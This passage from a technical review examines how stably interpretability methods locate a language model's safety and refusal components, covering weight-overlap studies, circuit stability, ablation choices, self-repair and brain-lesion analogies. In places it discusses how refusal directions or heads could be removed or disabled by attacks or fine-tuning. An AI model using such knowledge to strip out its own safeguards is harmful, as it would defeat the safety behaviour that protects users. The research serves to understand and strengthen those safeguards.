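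Li and colleagues then built datasets that each covered one type of harm. They used five for SNIP and Wanda, covering cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence. Datasets with more similar content tended to give more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. But five datasets make only ten pairs, and the correlations for SNIP on the smaller Llama-2 model were not statistically significant (*p* between 0.10 and 0.13). For SafeNeuron, they used 12 types of harm and found correlations of 0.12 to 0.28, so similarity of content accounted for at most 8% of the variation in overlap.

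This is some evidence that the subject of a request affects which weights matter, in line with the separate rows that Eswar and colleagues found for crime and medicine. But the researchers used only one dataset for each type of harm, so they can't separate differences between subjects from differences between samples. The evidence would be stronger if they had used several datasets for each type and compared the overlap between two drug datasets with the overlap between a drug dataset and a violence dataset, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with common and rare words.

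### Safety layers without a clear boundary

Li and colleagues could not complete enough of the SafeLayer method to compute an overlap. The method first compares how similar a model's outputs at each layer are for pairs of harmless questions and for pairs with one harmless and one harmful question. In the early layers, both kinds of pair look equally similar. A gap in similarity appears in the middle layers and later levels off. Li and colleagues found this pattern in all four models they tested, and it barely changed when they replaced the harmful questions with nine other sets.

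The second step is supposed to find where the safety layers end. It multiplies the weights in a candidate block by a constant, extends the block one layer at a time, and counts how often the model refuses 731 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. In most of the models, the block should end at the layer where refusals peak.

The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so Li and colleagues used keyword matching and GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4's judgments closely matched a human rater's, but neither method reproduced the published refusal count for Llama 2. They then tried two other sets of harmless questions. For Llama 2, the peaks appeared at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, and some datasets produced several peaks.

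The failure to match the published count might come from a different way of counting refusals, but that wouldn't explain why the peaks moved when only the questions changed. The study's most consistent result across datasets was the gap in the middle layers. However, a gap in activations doesn't show that those layers cause refusals.

### How much of the variation is noise

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much of this kind of disagreement comes from the model and how much from the method. It studied connections between components on simple language tasks, such as Franco's two-name task and choosing a later year.

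In GPT-2 small, they first computed the exact effect of each connection on each prompt by patching it and running the model again. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. Because the effects are exact, this variation is real, but it is moderate. If the effects of such a connection followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of prompts would fall between half and one and a half times the average effect, and the connection would help on nearly all of them.

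They then scored the same connections with the slope approximation that most searches use. The standard deviation of the scores now often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added at least as much variation as the model did.

Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the uncertainty tenfold, to about 5% of the mean for exact scores and 10% or more for approximate ones. This is precise enough to separate strong connections from weak ones, but not to rank connections that are nearly tied. Because a search has to draw its cut-off among these near-ties, small errors can change which connections it selects.

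To measure how large these changes are, Méloux and colleagues repeated whole searches on altered data. They used EAP-IG, a refinement of attribution patching that averages the slope over several points between two inputs. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.561 when they redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset (allowing repeats), 0.790 when they generated a new dataset of the same kind, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts.

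Redrawing the same prompts reduced the overlap between circuits more than rewording them did. A redrawn dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so the search has fewer distinct prompts to work from. If circuits depended heavily on wording, paraphrasing should have reduced the overlap more. The comparison is imperfect because the paraphrasing figure leaves out one of the three tasks, but it suggests that a shortage of distinct prompts can matter more than their phrasing.

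The choice of method can matter even more. For the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). Each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly the better description. The low overlaps on the other two tasks are less informative because the circuits there disagreed with the model on roughly 70% of prompts or more, and poor descriptions can be expected to differ from one another.

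Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the circuits found across at least 100 redraws of the data have an average pairwise overlap above 0.8. In the simple model of a common core, a pairwise overlap of 0.8 corresponds to an overlap of 0.44 across ten sets at once. By that standard, all of Li and colleagues' results for Wanda and SafeNeuron would pass before the subtraction, and most of their SNIP results would not.

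### When more data cannot settle the matter

Even a search with no noise might find more than one answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With the rest of the network removed, 85 different circuits got every answer right.

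They also tried to work out what each circuit computed by matching its neurons to logic gates such as AND and OR. On average, each of the 85 circuits had about 536 interpretations that fitted its activations perfectly. In this network, neither the location of the computation nor its algorithm was unique.

Some of the 85 circuits may be the same mechanism, since the count allows a circuit that is just another circuit plus a harmless connection. The full network also may not rely on a circuit that works on its own. Still, the result shows that more than one part of a network can reproduce the behaviour, however many inputs a researcher tests.

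A language model might have more or less of this ambiguity than the small networks. Widening the small networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so the two effects could work against each other.

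When researchers have several candidate circuits, they usually prefer the one with the highest faithfulness score, which measures how closely the output matches the full model's when they replace everything outside the circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size from four search methods on four language tasks. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher score did worse on new prompts. For three of the tasks, this meant giving the full model's answer less often, and for the later-year task, it meant giving a valid later year less often.

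Some of these reversals are probably near-ties, because each score came from only 100 prompts, but others are not. In a separate test on the later-year task, Geng and colleagues altered a published circuit in many ways and compared the results. When they filled in the missing signals with activations from other prompts, the worse circuit scored better in 4.4% of pairs. When they used zeros, the worse circuit scored better in 53.4% of pairs, and the better-scoring circuit gave a valid later year 25.5 percentage points less often on average. Two teams could find the same circuits on the same data and still report different ones because they used different kinds of ablation.

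### Keeping the parts that survive

One response to unstable lists is to report only the stable part. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this by running a search many times, each time deleting every example with some fixed probability *p*. Each run votes on each component. If the share of votes for including a component exceeds a threshold τ, the method certifies it as in the circuit. If the share against exceeds τ, it certifies the component as out, and otherwise it gives no verdict. The certified verdicts hold for any dataset that differs from the original by at most *r* added, removed or replaced examples:

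*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down

If each run deletes 90% of the examples and τ is 0.95, *r* is 5. The reasoning is simple. Suppose that someone replaces five examples. A run has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of deleting all five, in which case the replacement makes no difference. At worst, the other 41% of runs all change their votes, and a component that had 95% of the votes still has 54%. (The guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty, because the method estimates the vote shares from a limited number of runs.)

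On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary circuits and were at least as accurate. In image classifiers, they had up to 41% fewer neurons and were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image. For example, an ordinary circuit for recognising crocodiles included a neuron for birds that the certified circuit left out. These results favour the idea of a stable core, since the parts that varied with the data were mostly unnecessary for the task.

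But the guarantee covers only a handful of changed examples, while Li and colleagues replaced whole datasets. It also requires very heavy deletion, because with *p* at 50% and the same threshold, *r* would be zero. A run that sees only a tenth of the data will often miss a component that matters on a few unusual requests, so Anani and colleagues would probably leave such a component undecided or rule it out. That is an improvement for a task like recognising crocodiles, but for refusal, the rare component may be the one an attacker is looking for. Anani and colleagues did not test any safety behaviour.

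### Comparing whole rankings

Much of the trouble comes from cutting a ranking into parts that are in and parts that are out. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off by keeping a score for every connection *e*:

*c*(*e*) = average over examples of [result without *e* − result with *e*]

The result here is a measure of the model's performance. Sun calls the full set of scores a soft circuit and compares two soft circuits by the rank correlation between their scores, which is 1 if the connections are in the same order in both. To test a task, a researcher divides it into subtasks in one or more ways and computes a soft circuit for each subtask. For each way of dividing the task, the researcher averages the correlation over pairs of subtasks. The model is ε-circuit stable if all of these averages are above ε.

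Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Each number had one to eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks. When Sun linked subtasks whose soft circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families, such as problems where the first number is longer and problems where the second is longer. With a threshold of 0.4, all the subtasks formed one family.

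So the model seems to use some of the same connections for all addition, but to weight them differently depending on the form of the problem. Its accuracy also depended on the form. In some cases, swapping the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, even though the sum was the same. Noise alone would be unlikely to sort the subtasks into such orderly groups, so the grouping is better evidence of real variation than a low overlap score.

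Rank correlation is a weak measure here because it treats all connections alike. Gemma-2-2B has more than 79,000 connections, and most of them probably contribute very little to addition. The order of those unimportant connections can dominate the correlation, so we can't tell from a value of 0.6 whether the most important ones changed.

Sun also notes that stability isn't always desirable. Adding brackets to a logical expression can change its meaning, so a model that handles brackets correctly should treat the two versions differently. The same may hold for safety. Someone asking about self-harm needs a different answer from someone asking how to build a bomb, and a model that used identical parts for both might be giving the same stock refusal.

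### Training runs and training methods

The parts also vary between models. Bali and colleagues compared attention heads across models trained from different random starts and found that the least stable layer was near the middle in their 8- and 12-layer designs. Their study covered 26 designs, with 50 copies each of the smaller ones and five each of the largest. Stability fell sharply as they lengthened the test prompts from 5 tokens to 50. Prompt length alone probably explains some of that fall, because a head has fewer tokens to attend to in a short prompt, so two heads will look alike more often.

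Training with weight decay, which discourages large weights, made the heads in deeper models much more consistent while barely reducing performance. Bali and colleagues used different similarity measures for the heads and the residual stream, so we can't be sure how much more consistent the residual stream is than the heads. If the difference is real, a monitor that reads the residual stream may be easier to rebuild for a new model than one that reads particular heads.

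The refusal direction also depends on how the model was trained. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. The first trained the model to imitate good answers. The second also trained it to imitate written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third, ORPO, trained it to prefer a good answer to a bad one. In all three models, the refusal directions from imitating answers alone and from ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training on reasoning.

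In Llama, the important components also changed with the training method. After plain imitation, the largest effect came from an attention head in layer 30 that pushed against refusal (−0.33). Its score was −0.20 after training on reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. The feed-forward block in layer 31 dominated after training on reasoning (+0.90), while ORPO spread the effect over several blocks.

The three methods produced different behaviour as well as different mechanisms. On one set of jailbreaks and direct harmful requests, the Llama models gave harmful answers to 34.3%, 6.7% and 1.2% of prompts respectively. ORPO also used a different, smaller set of training prompts because it needs pairs of answers. Nguyen and colleagues compared one model per method in each family, so their results don't show how much two runs of the same method would differ, although the contrast with training on reasoning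 appeared in all three families. A developer who retrains a model to refuse more reliably should therefore repeat the search for its refusal heads, because the new training may have weakened the mechanism that the old list describes.

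## What an ablation shows when other parts compensate

Suppose two attention heads each add 3 to a model's refusal score, and the model refuses whenever the score is above 2. Removing one head lowers the score from 6 to 3, so the model still refuses, but removing both lowers it to 0, and the model complies. A researcher who ablates one head at a time and counts refusals will give both heads an importance of zero, even though the model needs at least one of them to refuse.

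In this example, a finer measurement would reveal the heads, because removing either one halves the score. It wouldn't help if a later layer capped the total at 3, since one head would then produce the same score as two, and removing either one alone would change nothing. Much of the evidence about which parts matter for safety comes from removing one part at a time, so a head whose removal has almost no effect may be idle or may have a substitute.

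### Causes that hide each other

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the problem to the definition of a cause that researchers assume in these experiments. The philosopher David Lewis held that an event E depends on an event C if E would happen given C and would not happen without it. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if either one of them had not thrown, so by this test its breaking depends on neither throw. This is called overdetermination, and the two heads with a capped score are another case of it.

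Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it had she missed. Philosophers call this preemption. Mueller suggests that ordinary ablations would find the first cause but not the backup. They would find even the first only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for its loss. Once researchers have identified the first cause, they can remove it and look for parts that matter only in its absence, but with overdetermination they have no such starting point.

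Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of several parts usually add up, so each one can be measured. Preemption was better documented.

The obvious remedy is to remove parts in groups, but a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and more than 178 million triples. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, which adds one part at a time, but like Sahara it could miss both heads. Mueller also recommends injecting activations, as in denoising. Adding either head's output to a harmless request would raise the request's score from 0 to 3 and produce a refusal, so this test would find both.

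### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found compensation while studying how GPT-2 small performs the two-name task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads attend to Mary's name and copy it to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, others that don't normally copy the name, which they called "backup name movers", began to do so. The researchers also found two heads that make the correct name less likely even in the intact model, and speculated that this might keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

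McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. For every layer, they measured its direct effect on the score of the model's preferred answer and how much that score changed when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the change from ablation was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be larger, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information.

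Later parts of the network were compensating. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

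Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't rely on any one of them. But DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so its backups must have another cause.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why a null result is ambiguous. One part outputs *x*, which normally equals an input *u*, and a later part adds *f*:

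*y* = *x* + *f*

With erasure, the later part always cancels the earlier one, so *f* is always −*x* and *y* is always 0. With self-repair, *f* is 0 as long as *x* equals *u*, and otherwise *f* is *u*. Setting *x* to 0 therefore leaves *y* at *u*, because a substitute takes over. So the ablation leaves *y* unchanged both for a part whose work never reaches the output and for one whose work the model can replace.

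A single head can combine these patterns. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2, one of the two heads that lower the correct name's score. It lowers a word's score when earlier layers already predict that word and the word has appeared in the text. When researchers ablate the heads that copy the name, this head has less to suppress, so its negative contribution shrinks. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task.

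### Repair that varies from token to token

The early studies used narrow sets of prompts, and the Hydra study ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families on samples of ordinary training text. They define:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

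When many of the heads in the later layers were disabled, other parts of the model made up for some of the loss on average. The amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, ranging from almost none to more than the full loss, in which case the model did better without the head. So even a well-measured average is a poor predictor of what disabling the head will do at a particular token.

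Some of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Just before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number, *S*′, and all the other contributions grow:

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

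If the original logit is 15, a head contributes 0.3 of it, and removing the head makes *S*/*S*′ equal to 1.02, then the first term is +0.300 and the second is −0.306. The logit falls by only 0.006, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they warn that the figure is only a rough guide.

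They also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is ablated. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7*x*, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3*x*. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation in a given case, but which neurons these were varied between cases. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A list of backups compiled from averages could therefore be just as incomplete as a static list of safety heads.

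Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that models refine their predictions step by step, with several heads able to do the same job. The first to detect that the job is needed would do it and mark it as finished. If that head were removed, a later head would find the job unfinished and do it instead. They note in support that GPT-2's backup heads copy names in some ordinary text, and also do so in the two-name task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have backups. They conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

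### Treating every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later parts of the model respond to an earlier part in fixed proportion to its signal, whether or not anyone has intervened. Some of these later parts, they say, oppose the signal, so removing it also removes their opposition, which looks like a backup compensating for the loss.

The researchers gave four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in one detail, and asked the models to answer "True" or "False". They scored each answer by its margin, the average logit of the right verdict words minus that of the wrong ones. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons with a large influence on the verdict. Replacing the core's activation with its activation from the other statement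 in the pair reduced the margin by 53–57%.

Instead of only removing the core's signal, they varied it. Let *m* be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. At dose λ, they set the neuron to:

*a*(λ) = *m* − (λ/2)Δ

A dose of +1 is the normal activation, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the activation from the opposite statement. Any replacement value *v* therefore corresponds to some dose, λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ. This invented example shows how much the dose can depend on the pair of statements:

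| Value given to the neuron | Dose if its activations are 8 (true) and 2 (false) | Dose if they are 5.2 (true) and 4.8 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal value on the true statement | +1 | +1 |
| The midpoint, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A dataset mean of 4.4 | −0.2 | −3 |
| Its value on the false statement | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −1.7 | −25 |

A researcher who sets this neuron to zero intends to delete its signal, but in both pairs this reverses the signal instead, by a factor of 25 in the second pair. Mean ablation does better on average but can still be far off when the two activations are close. In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, it reached doses as large as 5.1. Resample ablation gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, if the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind, and near −1 if it comes from the opposite kind. These variations in dose could explain some of the noise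 in earlier measurements of self-repair, although nobody has tested that on ordinary text.

### A line instead of a switch

Ahmad and colleagues then looked at 81 later components, 54 of them neurons and the rest pieces of larger weight matrices. They had chosen these because their weights promote or suppress words to do with truth and falsity. With the core held at a given dose, they replaced a component's activation with its value on the opposite statement, where they held the core at the mirror-image dose. The resulting fall in the margin is the component's contribution, *E*. They found that it approximately follows a straight line:

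*E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution when the core's signal is neutral, and γ is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes less as the core's signal gets stronger. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. Of the 81 components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and of these 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold for components chosen differently.

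Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma shows how a counterweight can pass for a backup. Adding the fitted lines for true and false statements gives approximately:

*E*(λ) = −0.44 − 1.45λ

In the intact model, where λ is +1, the line gives −1.9, so the neuron pushes against the correct verdict. The line gives −0.4 with a neutral core and +1.0 with a reversed core. The measured values were −2.1 for the intact model and +1.1 for the reversed core. Someone who compared only these two conditions would see the neuron switch from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it, and might infer that the reversal had brought the neuron into use. On the dose account, the neuron was active from the start and the way it responds did not change.

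If a component switched on only when the core failed, its contribution would instead stay flat as the signal weakened, then jump. Experiments that compare an intact model with an ablated one can't distinguish a linear change from a jump, because they measure only two points.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the line by fitting it at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then measuring the contributions at +½ and −½. The typical error was about 9% of a component's range, and the line accounted for 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but weaker evidence that it is straight, because a curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements considerably better than the line.

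The researchers also scored these predictions on averages over roughly 480 to 600 pairs of statements per model. If a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair, the average could still change smoothly. To rule that out, they would need to plot the response for individual pairs.

The claim that counterweights were active all along also need not hold for every component. A component with an own value of +1 and a γ of −1 contributes nothing in the intact model and +1 when the core's signal is neutral. Measured by its contribution, it would look dormant until someone ablated the core. Its sensitivity to the core exists before the ablation but may not show up as opposition.

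*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that later parts of a model routinely oppose earlier ones. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just added to the residual stream, during ordinary processing and at nearly every token. When the researchers strengthened the previous layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer sometimes did more than stop opposing it and added a little of it back. They caution that this response may be a separate mechanism.

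They also counted about one more of these corrections per token for every additional 1,000 tokens of text. An ablation may therefore not produce the same compensation late in a long conversation as it does on a short prompt. But GPT-2 doesn't show the layer-by-layer pattern, so that pattern can't explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found there.

### What the weights predict, and a second task

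If compensation is built in, researchers should be able to see some of it before they run any experiment. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector that the core writes to the residual stream aligns with the weights that a later component uses to read the stream. In each of the four models, the rank correlation between this alignment and the size of γ was between 0.55 and 0.82. Alignment doesn't predict γ's sign, so researchers could use it to shortlist components coupled to the core but not to identify which are counterweights. It also correlated about as strongly with how much a component contributes in the intact model, so it isn't a specific test for compensation.

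They repeated the dose experiment on the two-name task in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Ten heads in the published circuit are in later layers, so they could respond. Seven of them fit the line, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times the next largest. Five of the seven, which Wang and colleagues had labelled backups, had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

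Two other backup heads didn't measurably respond, possibly because the third name mover was still working, so the experiment hadn't created the conditions in which those heads take over. The last of the ten heads had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the copy-suppression head. The count of seven depends partly on the measurement convention, since all ten heads passed the test for a reliable slope under another convention from the same study.

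The dose account is the most specific explanation of self-repair so far, but its range is narrow. The main evidence comes from one task, with the answer read at a single token. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and only ten of the 68 components still follow their lines. Many zero ablations may fall in that region. Ahmad and colleagues say they can't rule out components that really do switch on after an ablation. They conjecture that models may also contain counterweights to refusal, which would explain partial recovery after someone removes a refusal direction.

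### How the choice of ablation changes the result

An ablation can also make a part look too important. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried, and only this harm reflects what the part was contributing. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which may give later layers false information about the input or put them in a state that never arose during training.

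To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant value that does the least damage across a whole dataset:

*a*\* = the constant *a* that minimises the average loss when the part always outputs *a*

The loss here is the difference between the altered model's predictions and the original's. Like the other constants, *a*\* carries no information about the particular prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from zero ablation to spoofing. For the median component in GPT-2 small on the two-name task, optimal ablation did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage that the usual methods record comes from the replacement.

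Optimal ablation replaces a part's output with the constant that best preserves the model's performance, which can make a safety-relevant part look unimportant. Suppose a head adds 3 to the refusal score on every harmful request and nothing on harmless ones. If the dataset contains only harmful requests, the best constant also adds 3, so the model refuses exactly as before and the head's measured importance is zero. Mean ablation over the same dataset has the same flaw. Including harmless requests reveals the head's importance, because no constant can add 3 on harmful requests and nothing on harmless ones.

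So the replacement value partly determines what the experiment tests. In the two-name task, zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to compute that too. Mean ablation keeps this information, so a smaller circuit may be enough. The result also depends on whether researchers disable heads or the connections between components. When Wang and colleagues disabled heads outside their circuit, 87% of the score gap between the two names remained. When other researchers disabled the connections outside it instead, the gap grew to nearly 150% of its original size.

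In Zhou and colleagues' tests, flattening a safety head's attention had a large effect, while shrinking its output had almost none. Spoofing could help explain the large effect, and compensation could help explain the small one, but the experiments can't establish either explanation.

### Reading null results and large effects

If ablating one head leaves refusal unchanged, this shows only that the head wasn't needed on those prompts, with everything else intact and with that replacement value. The head may still contribute. The evidence that it contributes nothing is much stronger if its direct effect is also near zero, if injecting its output into other prompts has no effect, and if removing it together with likely substitutes reduces refusal no more than removing the substitutes alone. Neuroscientists use a similar approach when they analyse damage to several areas at once.

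If ablating a head has a large effect, the behaviour is sensitive to the value the researcher changed. If the effect persists under several kinds of ablation, including one chosen to do little damage, it is evidence that the head was contributing something. The size of the effect is still an unreliable measure of the head's contribution, because other parts may compensate. For example, if a head adds 3 to a score and other parts restore 70% of that after the ablation, the score drops by only 0.9. Ablating a head that adds 1 lowers the score more if no other part compensates.

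Rushing and Nanda don't think this makes circuit searches hopeless. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so an underestimate will rarely remove them from the list. The parts most likely to be misclassified are those near the cut-off and those whose loss other parts almost fully make up for. The second group is the greater worry for a safety list, because the model may depend on such a part once fine-tuning or an attack disables its substitute.

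### Whether compensation counts as degeneracy

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, without learning or any change to the weights. It also counts as degeneracy if a different part performs the same function as the ablated one. When rescaling restores a score, no other part takes over that function, and the remaining parts just have more effect on the score.

The release of a counterweight is easier to mistake for degeneracy. Suppose a head adds 6 to the refusal score on harmful requests and 2 on harmless ones, and a later neuron subtracts half of whatever the head adds:

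| | Harmful request | Harmless request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | +6 | +2 | 4 |
| Later neuron | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Both together | +3 | +1 | 2 |
| After zeroing the head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The head's direct effect on the score for harmful requests was 6, but removing it lowers the score by only 3, so half the loss appears to have been repaired. However, the two parts together no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because the neuron depended on the head for that distinction.

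A degenerate substitute would have to get the information by another route. GPT-2's backup name movers are plausible examples because they can find and copy a name themselves, even if their response to the name movers is as smooth as Ahmad and colleagues report. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) found evidence of redundant refusal-related features that stay dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed. Researchers could test whether such features are real substitutes by suppressing the earlier ones and comparing the model's response to harmful and harmless requests. Newly active features that raise the refusal score only for harmful requests are doing the same job as the earlier ones, while features that raise it equally for both are not recognising harm, even if the model goes on refusing.

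## What brain lesions can and cannot locate

Ablation has a much older counterpart in neurology. Doctors study people who have lost part of the brain, find out what they can no longer do, and infer what the lost part was for. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca described Victor Leborgne, a patient who could say little except "tan" and had damage to the left frontal lobe. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues, 2023) counts this among the cases that founded the method. Leborgne's case helped link speech production to the lower frontal lobe, and Henry Molaison's case helped link memory to the hippocampi, which lie deep in the temporal lobes.

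Karl Lashley tried to find where a memory was stored by damaging one brain area after another in rodents performing maze and visual tasks. He never found the location, as Denny, Lebois and Ramirez (2017) recount in *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, and his failure encouraged the idea that memory depends on many connected circuits.

Neuroscientists still disagree about functional localization, the claim that a function depends on a particular, bounded part of the brain. Much of their disagreement is about what can be inferred from brain damage, so it is also relevant to experiments that disable attention heads.

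### Double dissociation

Suppose damage to area A leaves someone unable to repeat long sentences but still able to repeat single words. Area A may be specialised for long sentences, or long sentences may just be harder, in which case damage almost anywhere would affect them first.

To rule out the second explanation, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to B does the reverse. A difference in difficulty can't produce both results. Bayat Makou and colleagues found this pattern for copying and recall in their small transformers.

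A double dissociation still doesn't show that each task has a part of its own. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, cite work by David Plaut and Tim Shallice from 1993, which showed in small artificial networks that graded damage can cause crossed deficits without separate modules. A simple invented case shows one way this can happen. Let A and B each equal 1 when intact and 0 when destroyed, and let a task succeed if its score is at least 2:

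task 1 = 3A + B

task 2 = A + 3B

Destroying part A lowers the score on task 1 from 4 to 1, which counts as a failure, and the score on task 2 from 4 to 3, which still counts as a success. Destroying part B does the reverse. A researcher who recorded only success and failure would assign one task to each part, although both parts contribute to both tasks. Counting a language model's refusals has the same weakness, because it records only whether the model refused.

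The absence of a double dissociation is also hard to interpret. The harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues identified show only a single dissociation, because adding the harmfulness direction changed both a model's judgement of harm and whether it refused. We would expect this if recognising harm leads to refusal, since disturbing an early step also disturbs the steps that depend on it. Two steps can therefore be distinct even if every intervention on the earlier one also affects the later one.

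### The case against localization

Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024), in *The tip of the iceberg*, argue that human neuroscience has relied too heavily on localization. They draw on three claims, each of which undermines a different inference from damage:

- Brain areas more often take part in several kinds of thinking than in one, so a deficit may reveal only one of an area's roles.
- Several systems can support the same function (degeneracy), so the lack of a deficit doesn't show that an area has no role.
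- What an area does depends on the situation and on the rest of the network, so a result may hold only under the conditions tested.

They also think the usual statistical methods make brain function look more localized than it is. Researchers test each small area separately and keep only those that pass a strict threshold, which discards the weaker parts of a widespread signal. Later studies concentrate on the areas that passed. The same could happen with language models if one team publishes a list of 20 safety heads and other teams study only those.

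Noble and colleagues expect more specialised circuits for basic sensory processing and for automatic reactions, such as fleeing from a bee, so they don't claim that all parts of the brain are interchangeable. They also accept that a function may regularly involve a certain area, and object only to concluding from this that the area is necessary. The remaining dispute is mostly about how localised each function is, which has to be settled one function at a time.

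### Mapping lesions to networks

Joutsa and colleagues had defended lesion studies a year earlier. Scans of healthy people show which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them, while lesions give causal evidence. If a lesion in area X impairs ability Y, damaging X is enough to impair Y, although damage elsewhere might also impair it.

Symptoms often fail to map to one brain region. People can develop amnesia, for instance, from lesions outside the hippocampus. Lesion network mapping addresses this by using an atlas of connections in healthy brains to find what each lesion site is connected to, and then looking for connections that the sites share. In one study, 11 lesions that had happened to relieve patients' tremor were in different places but belonged to a single circuit. The circuit's hub was the part of the thalamus that surgeons already target to treat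 tremor, which is encouraging because the surgeons had arrived at it independently.

In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argued that the method gives nearly the same map for very different conditions. They reduced its standard form to a sum:

map(*r*) = Σ C(*m*, *r*), added up over the patients' lesion sites *m*

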